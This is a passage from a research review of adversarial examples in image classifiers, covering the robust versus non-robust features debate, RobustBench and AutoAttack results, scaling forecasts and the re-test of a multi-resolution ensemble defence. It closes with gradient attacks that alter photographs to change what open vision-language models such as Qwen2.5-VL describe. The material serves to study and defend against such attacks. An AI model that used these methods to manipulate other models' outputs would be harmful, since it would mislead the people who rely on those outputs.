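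The two groups also disagree about training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that it made networks moderately more robust to attacks, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit and a large loss of accuracy. Their networks and tasks differed, so both results may be right, but neither makes training on noise a substitute for adversarial training.

### Changing the resolution of the same pictures

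Enlarging the same pictures tests whether higher dimension makes them easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin had enlarged MNIST digits and seen no such effect for a linear classifier. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, ordinary neural networks became much easier to fool. But the researchers proved that this enlargement doesn't change the best achievable robustness. Doubling the width allows exactly twice the L2 perturbation, which is the same change per pixel. Adversarially trained networks followed that rule closely, so Shafahi and colleagues attributed the ordinary networks' extra weakness to training.

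They suspected that the variety of the pictures matters more than their dimension. CIFAR-10 pictures and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have nearly the same dimension (3,072 and 3,136 values), yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

Copied pixels add no detail, so these tests couldn't show what happens with real photographs. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues reported experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that shrank large pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. One collection showed vegetable seeds, another showed dishes of food, and the third held pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task was to name the generator. The team trained 192 networks, covering four designs and four training or defence methods at each resolution.

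They first checked whether the theorems apply. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary. For the seeds, the typical side of that box was 0.45 at a width of 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 pixels. The classes therefore occupy a rapidly shrinking part of the space, and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing useful about them. Even at 32 pixels, it would apply only once the typical change reached about half the range from black to white. The volumes are rough because the researchers had to expand a few hundred originals per class into at least 30,000 altered copies to calculate them. But the volumes would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the guarantee to be useful.

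Perturbations nevertheless shrank as resolution rose. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The study reports this change as mean squared error, converted here into the typical change per value (in grey levels out of 255) and the total L2 length.

| Collection | Per value, 64 pixels | Per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
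|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI image generators | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In mean squared error, the drop is about 6-fold for food and more than 20-fold for the generators. The total length of the perturbation grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. To keep the change per value the same, it would have had to grow by a factor of 6.25, as the width did. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, needed on average two to four times as much mean squared error as attacks that accept any wrong label. They also became easier at higher resolution.

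Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concluded that high dimension is a fundamental factor, but left open whether it acts through geometry, the data or the design of the networks. Geometry alone may not force the decline, because a classifier could shrink a 400-pixel picture to 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring values and use the 64-pixel network. Averaging can't increase the typical change per value, so this classifier would have roughly the smaller network's robustness and its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Shafahi and colleagues had listed such a reduction among the possible ways around their theorems. The large networks lose that robustness when they learn to use the finer detail, which makes them more accurate but gives an attacker more values to change.

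## 2018 to 2023: the claim that networks rely on real but fragile patterns

A network trades robustness for accuracy when it uses finer detail that makes it both more accurate and easier to fool. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed artificial data on which no classifier can avoid this trade-off. They wanted to explain why, in their experiments, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training pictures, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when there were many. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar trade-off across 18 ImageNet networks, where smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate networks.

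### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the artificial data has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y the rest of the time.
- Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of any one weak number matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that ignores x₁ and uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁ alone.

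An attacker who can change each number by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak number. This moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accurate classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The change to any single weak number isn't noticeable, because each already varies by about 1. A change of 0.06 can't turn an x₁ of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is still right 95% of the time.

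Combining x₁ and the weak numbers more cleverly doesn't help much. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that x₁ is correct, here 95%. The attack makes the weak numbers look like those of the opposite class, so an attacked input with a correct x₁ is indistinguishable from a natural input of the other class with a wrong x₁. Such natural inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy misclassifies only 1% of the data, so it must get at least four fifths of these inputs right by following the weak numbers instead of x₁. It therefore gets at least four fifths of the matching attacked inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 1/5, or 19%. More training data would not change this, because the theorem applies even to the best possible classifier.

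The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation of 2014, where many small changes add up. Tsipras and colleagues added a reason why classifiers give weight to the weak numbers. Each one improves accuracy a little, so training uses all of them. By this account, the affected data sets will be those with many weakly predictive directions. Tanay and Griffin's half-noise pictures have no such directions. The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since every classifier trained on such data will rely on the same weak numbers.

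Photographs may differ from the artificial data, where a change of 2η can turn the weak numbers of one class into those of the other. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classes are too far apart for a change within the usual budget to do that. Tsipras and colleagues allowed for this possibility and pointed out that trained networks might rely on fragile patterns even where a perfect classifier exists. Some of the lost accuracy may also be avoidable, since *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of it to the difficulty of learning certain features during adversarial training.

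### What counts as a feature

A team from the same MIT group then made the claim about real pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1:

- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is above zero, so that it agrees with the label on average.
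- It is robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] is also above zero, so that it still agrees on average after the worst allowed perturbation of every picture.
- It is useful but non-robust if the ordinary average is clearly positive and the worst-case average is negative, so that an attacker can reverse the agreement.

In the example with 10,000 weak numbers, an attack with a budget of 0.06 lowers the usefulness of x₁ from 0.90 to 0.84. The same attack lowers the usefulness of the weak numbers' scaled average from 0.95 to −0.95.

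Ordinary training favors patterns only for how well they predict the label, so a pattern that people can't see can be as useful to a classifier as ears or a tail. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary pictures contain many such patterns and that adversarial perturbations work by reversing them. They tested this by changing the training pictures while keeping the training method the same.

### Filtering the pictures through a robust network

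If fragile patterns in the data cause the errors, removing those patterns should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Nobody can list the patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Take a training picture x and a different, randomly chosen training picture as a starting point.
2. Change the starting picture by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer gives nearly the same values for it as for x.
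3. Give the result the label of x, and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on ordinary test pictures.

The new pictures should contain whatever the robust network uses to recognise x. Anything left over from the starting picture is unrelated to the label, so it should be useless for learning. The control used the same procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two L2 budgets.

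| Training | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy on adversarial examples at the smaller perturbation limit from 4.5% to 48.2%. This is evidence against any explanation in which the network's design or the ordinary training method produces adversarial examples regardless of the data.

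The gain is smaller than it looks, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L-infinity budgets. At 8/255, the network trained on filtered pictures had an accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They then used the network trained on filtered pictures as a filter, and the pictures it produced looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one. They argue that a network can still find fragile patterns inside the robust ones, so training it on filtered pictures does not force it to use the robust patterns the way the original filter network did.

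### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

The other experiment is the more surprising one, and most of the later argument is about it. It removes the useful visible patterns and keeps the fragile ones:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class t.
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, that makes the network classify the picture as t.
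4. Label the altered picture t. To a person, it looks like an unaltered picture with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the label t at random. In the other, t was always the next class on the list, so every altered dog was labeled "frog". They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, where random guessing would be about 10% and 11% accurate, respectively.

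| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Nine-group ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the next-class version, every training picture with the label "frog" showed a dog, yet the new network could recognise many ordinary frogs.

Suppose instead that the perturbations had carried no real signal. The original network might, for instance, have responded to a certain faint speckle as "frog" by accident. The attack would then have added that speckle to the dogs, and the new network would have learned that the speckle means "frog". This would not have helped it on the test pictures, because ordinary frogs don't have the speckle. Its accuracy would have been near 10% with random labels and close to zero with next-class labels, where the only other thing to learn was that dogs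 are frogs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes essentially this argument.

A control experiment nearly matched that prediction. Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures to fool a robust network instead, using perturbations too small to change much in the patterns that network used. A new network trained on these pictures had an accuracy of 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-class labels. The network trained with next-class labels had learned from what the pictures visibly showed, because it was right 65.5% of the time when every test label was also moved to the next class. The network trained with next-class labels on examples made for an ordinary network matched only 16.2% of the moved test labels, compared with 43.7% of the correct ones. Its training pictures contained both visible patterns and patterns people can't see, with conflicting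 labels, and it mostly relied on the ones people can't see.

### A mismatch instead of a malfunction

This account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns belong to the data, two networks trained on different pictures of the same kind will both learn them, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one will reverse it for the other. That would explain the transfer seen in 2013 between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Ilyas and colleagues also used the account to predict that the network designs that learned most from next-class pictures made with ResNet-50 would be the ones its adversarial examples fooled most often. They trained networks of five designs on those pictures, and the results matched the prediction. Five designs are not many, but earlier explanations had not suggested such a relationship.

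On this view, the network did what training required by learning patterns that really do predict the label, but a change people consider tiny can reverse those patterns. Reducing overfitting or adding more data of the same kind would not remove such errors. Training has to steer the network away from the fragile patterns, as adversarial training does. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved for a small convolutional network on artificial data that this method strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones.

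A small example shows how this differs from Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, which looks the same mathematically. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions that differ only in their means. The best classifier then weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance. If one feature has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their weights are 1 and 10. Adding the second feature raises accuracy from 84% to 92%, but it cuts the distance from the centre of each class to the boundary from 1 to 0.2. The boundary has tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary, as Tanay and Griffin described, but this can't be overfitting because the tilt improves accuracy on new data. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training in this setting behaves as if every direction varied more than it does,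 which reduces the weight on the fragile feature.

### Replication, leaks and copying

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results, because findings about adversarial examples are easy to get wrong, and published six comments in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each independently reprogrammed the wrong-label experiment and found that it worked. None of the commenters failed to replicate a result.

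Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether visible features could explain part of these results. An attack that pushes a dog towards "cat" also makes its visible features very slightly more catlike. When labels are random, the picture's other visible features don't consistently contradict this change, so a new network might learn from it. Goh measured the effect with a linear classifier restricted to ten features that small perturbations provably can't reverse. It classified 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly when trained on the random-label pictures, well above chance, but only 6.81% when trained on the next-class pictures, below chance. The random-label result therefore partly reflects visible features, and the lower figure of 43.7%, from the next-class pictures, is the better evidence for fragile ones.

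*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify images from wrongly labelled pictures even without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, to an accuracy of 63.1%, and kept the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

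In Wallace's interpretation, the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them copies that network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their hypothesis, because a copy can be accurate on new pictures only if the original network relied on patterns that hold for new pictures. That seems right about accuracy, but the clothing experiment shows that a network can learn about digits from pictures that contain none. So the altered dog pictures may work just by revealing how the first network responds to small changes, even if nothing in them resembles a frog.

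Goh (2019) also challenged the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, such as an ear detector with a speckle detector. The mixture agrees with the label because of the ears, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the speckle, so it meets the definition even though its fragile part is useless. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but replied that their next-class experiment rules out such mixtures. With a mixture, the attack would have changed only the speckle and left the ears with the wrong label, so the new network would have failed on ordinary pictures.

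### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

The most damaging comment, at least for the strong version of the claim, was Nakkiran's. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ten extra networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design as the target f, each from a different random start, and then searched within the usual limit for an altered picture x′ that minimises

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

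The first term pushes f towards the wrong label t. The second keeps the other networks at the correct label y, so it penalises any pattern they share with f. This search should have failed if adversarial examples could work only by reversing shared patterns.

It succeeded almost every time. The table compares it with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and gives the results of the next-class experiment for both. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network gave an ordinary test picture its correct label and how often it gave the next label on the list.

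| Search and budget | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | Correct label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

These examples don't transfer, and a network trained on them learns only to label dogs as frogs, as expected if the errors were accidents of a single network. Both searches succeed on nearly every picture at 8/255, so nearly every picture has both kinds of adversarial example close by, and the search method determines which kind is found.

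Ilyas and colleagues had found that the new network relied more on the fragile patterns than on the visible ones, and they stressed this again in their reply. Nakkiran's PGD rows support this for L2, but only narrowly and at five times the standard budget. For L-infinity, however, the network gave ordinary test pictures the next label on the list, as it had learned to do from the visible patterns, 40.4% of the time and the correct label only 23.7% of the time. The network still learned something from the fragile patterns, but whether it relies on them more than on the visible ones depends on the norm and the budget.

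Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns by any sensible standard. Each picture is all white or all black with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel value was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture, because fitting the wrong labels had forced its output to vary sharply. When training stopped after one pass, before the network had memorised the data, it was robust. In this case overfitting does cause adversarial examples, as Tanay and Griffin had supposed, though the data were built for the purpose.

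Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that removing the accidental errors would leave the examples that do. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the proposed link between transfer and useful patterns. The new data set, they added, fitted the trend from their five network designs. The reply is fair, and the original paper now has a footnote with the same clarification, but its title and abstract had suggested the stronger claim, and many people understood it that way.

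### Other ways of learning

All these networks had learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues argued that a truly useful pattern should also help networks that learn without labels. They tested three ways of learning without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal values to different views of one picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. They used each method to train networks on CIFAR-10 pictures that had been filtered through a robust or an ordinary network, then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features.

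Li and colleagues reported each result as a fraction of the accuracy obtained with unfiltered pictures. The lowest fraction for any method was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A picture filtered through an ordinary network still looks like the random picture it started from, whose class has nothing to do with the label. A method that learns by filling in missing patches will learn about what the picture mostly shows, which is the wrong object. It could do badly on this test even if the faint patterns predict the label well. The paper's transfer results are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three designs of network trained on labels, but seldom between networks trained by different methods,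 even when the design was the same. The fragile patterns a network uses therefore depend on what training rewards as well as on the data.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the wrong-label experiment on five collections of small medical images instead of everyday photographs. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was well above chance in all five, for example 59% for tissue slides (chance 11%) and 82% for chest X-rays of pneumonia (chance 50%). They used only random labels, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, and the fragile patterns seem to help only on images like the training images. On such images of tissue slides, the ordinary network was 88.6% accurate and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. After blurring,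 noise and similar changes, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one's to 45.8%.

Fragile patterns may sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that an adversarially trained network was right on 4.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures that an ordinary network of the same design got wrong, while the reverse was true of 10.0%. Removing fine detail from the pictures in the first group corrected the ordinary network on 31.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues read this as fragile patterns pointing to the wrong class. The evidence is weaker than the figure suggests, because the ordinary network had got every picture in this group wrong, so any change could only raise its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group and added nearly as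 many others, as one would expect if many of the errors were close calls.

### How many adversarial examples are of each kind

Crawford and colleagues tried to count how many adversarial examples exploit errors peculiar to one network. They first confirmed the main results on CIFAR-10. The wrong-label experiment gave 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels, and the figures fell to 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's kind of perturbation. They then trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and measured how much an adversarial example made for the original changed the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the copies' output changed as much as it typically does between two natural pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the copies hardly responded, so the error was peculiar to one network. The table shows the share of successful PGD examples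 that scored below 0.10.

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The measure assumes that anything that transfers between copies is a real pattern in the data, which may not hold when the copies share a design and training method. However, another test supports the same conclusion. Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the altered pictures, as they had the training pictures. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label.

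The two kinds also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the network's parameters change slightly, cut the share of low scores at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change per pixel value needed to move the patterns that the copies share stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This difference suggests that adversarial examples have more than one cause.

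Several independent teams have reproduced the next-class experiment, and nobody has explained its result without assuming that the perturbations contain patterns that generalize to new pictures. This is good evidence that some adversarial examples exploit such patterns, but not all of them do, since Nakkiran's examples do not and Crawford's team reproduced them. At 8/255, the distance used in most published experiments, PGD mostly finds patterns that networks share. Errors within 1/255 of a picture are more often peculiar to one network, so the feature account is weakest at the small distances that first made adversarial examples surprising. The account also leaves open why networks trained on labels settle on the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation based on how networks store their features.

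## 2018 to today: how current models compare with people

Ordinarily trained image classifiers still have an adversarial example very close to almost every picture. RobustBench's baseline network, which was trained in the ordinary way, classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), changes of nearly the same size reduced an ordinary face classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to zero. Networks trained to resist such changes do much better, but they still misclassify many altered pictures that people can recognize.

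### Four attacks in a row

RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each network:

- Untargeted Auto-PGD is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels. Its loss doesn't change when all the logits grow by the same factor, so the trick that protected distilled networks doesn't work against it.
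- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The face experiment shows why one attack isn't enough. A second network, trained with a privacy defence, kept 88.8% accuracy against Square Attack and 16.9% against FAB, but only 0.9% against either version of Auto-PGD. Its robust accuracy was 0%, because at least one attack succeeded on each of the 1,024 pictures.

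Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, so RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found in a separate column. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once someone added adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy against the 2017 attack and is now listed at 44.04%.

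Tests that use a fixed set of attacks also overestimate the robustness of some designs more than others. For this reason, the RobustBench ranking mostly excludes models with random steps or no usable gradient. RobustBench also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence.

### The best networks on the board

The table gives the lowest known robust accuracy for the leading CIFAR networks, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench and the ImageNet row from *VanillaBench*.

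| Pictures and L-infinity budget | Network | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on the board, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on the board, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on the board, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Under attack, the leading CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks each misclassify about 21% of the pictures they classify correctly when unaltered. An ordinary network misclassifies close to 100% of such pictures. The ImageNet network's true failure rate may be slightly higher, because it uses an added processing step called MeanSparse, and stronger attacks lowered the scores of CIFAR networks with the same step by two to three points.

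Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points for ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The leading robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

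Progress on the board seems to have stalled. In July 2026 its newest model still dated from 2024.

### What more computing power would buy

Much of the gain since 2017 came from larger networks and from millions of artificial training pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work out how far this could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures, and fitted the resulting test loss with the formula

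L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E′ is the loss that remains however large they get.

B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. The usual measure of this is called FID, and it is zero when generated pictures have the same statistics as real ones. The fitted relation is

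E′ = E·(1 + FID)^p and B′ = B·(1 + FID)^q,

where p and q are two more constants. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of generated pictures that had played no part in the fitting.

Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. According to the formula, the network and the data should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing power is best used on roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as many pictures. Earlier networks were too large. Using the same amount of computing as the previous best model, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger run produced the 73.71% in the table.

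The forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic pictures. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. I wouldn't rely on the exact ceiling, because the largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations and the forecast extends the curve by nearly nine powers of ten. It also covers only one family of networks, one training method and one small set of pictures.

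 The evidence is much better for the slow improvement within the tested range.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

A ceiling may exist partly because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, the 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these pictures. The people correctly labelled about 64% on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

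Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as still fitting its label if two of the four raters chose that label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those 727, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to most raters.

It is not clear that those 727 pictures still belong to their original class, so they do not count as adversarial examples in the sense used here. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, but the network still misclassifies 1,902 pictures that people can usually recognize.

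The test was small, and all three raters worked on the study. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny and sometimes hard to make out, although the raters did clearly better on the unaltered versions, which they saw afterwards. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, since the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. The evidence is stronger that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see. The wide gaps between classes in CIFAR-10 don't rule this out, because they separate only the pictures in the dataset.

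### A defence without adversarial training

In August 2024, two researchers at Google DeepMind reported robustness close to the best on the board from a network that had never trained on an adversarial example. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from the idea that people never judge an object from one frozen frame, because their eyes keep moving and most of the visual field is blurred. Their network works as follows:

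1. It makes copies of the picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast.
2. It enlarges the copies to the same size and classifies them all together.
3. A simple linear classifier at each of many layers makes its own prediction.
4. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions.

The separate predictions matter because an attack on the last layer leaves most earlier layers unaffected. When an attack made the whole network label a dog as a car, most earlier layers still responded to a dog. Averaging the layers would let an attacker change the answer by making one of them extremely confident. To prevent any single layer from deciding the answer, CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest remaining score for each class.

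Combining three such networks gave about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the leading models. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 pictures, so chance could easily move them by four points. But attacks on the network changed pictures in ways that looked meaningful to people, such as adding cat-like features when the target was "cat". Earlier robust networks had shown this too.

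The first re-test, in November 2024, wrongly reported that a tailored attack cut robust accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to a bug. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. The researchers who ran the attack acknowledged the mistake within days.

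*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the corrected re-test. It combines the work of the original attackers with that of a second group that had been testing the defence separately. The two groups trained the network with the released code and attacked 100 pictures from each collection. This time they saved the altered pictures and checked them with a separate program.

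| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over many random versions | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from either group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

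Removing CrossMax during the search for adversarial examples caused the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The examples found this way still fooled the full network, so CrossMax had made errors harder to find more than it had prevented them. The random noise also made errors harder to find. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture, it was full of spikes, and averaging over the noise made it much smoother.

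They also tried a check that could have warned of this. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an error nearby, then ran the original attack, which found the error only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues could not re-test the larger models behind the 72% and 78% figures, because nobody had released them. Fort tested a stronger version of the network with a correctly limited attack and measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, though he called the figure preliminary. That is less than half of the original 48%, and the claim to rival adversarial training has not held up. The network still seems to have gained some robustness, since an ordinary one would score zero.

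Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled the network, a house that it labelled a road and a sea that it labelled a mountain, along with a short list of possible answers. The audience mostly agreed with the network. Two chosen pictures are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with what Bartoldson's team found with thousands. Zhang and colleagues also saw meaning in some of the changes in their own examples, but not in others.

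### Models that take pictures and text

Many current models give written answers to questions about a picture. A visual encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, another layer converts these into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute gradients through these stages back to the pixels, so the old gradient-based methods still apply.

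In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) altered 100 ImageNet photographs to attack three open models, Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and asked each model "What is shown in the image?" They limited the change to each pixel value to between 0.002 and 0.005, or about half a grey level to 1.3 grey levels out of 255. At the lowest limit, the models' descriptions kept much the same meaning. Towards the highest, the stronger attacks did clearly more damage than the weaker ones, and Qwen2.5-VL was affected most.

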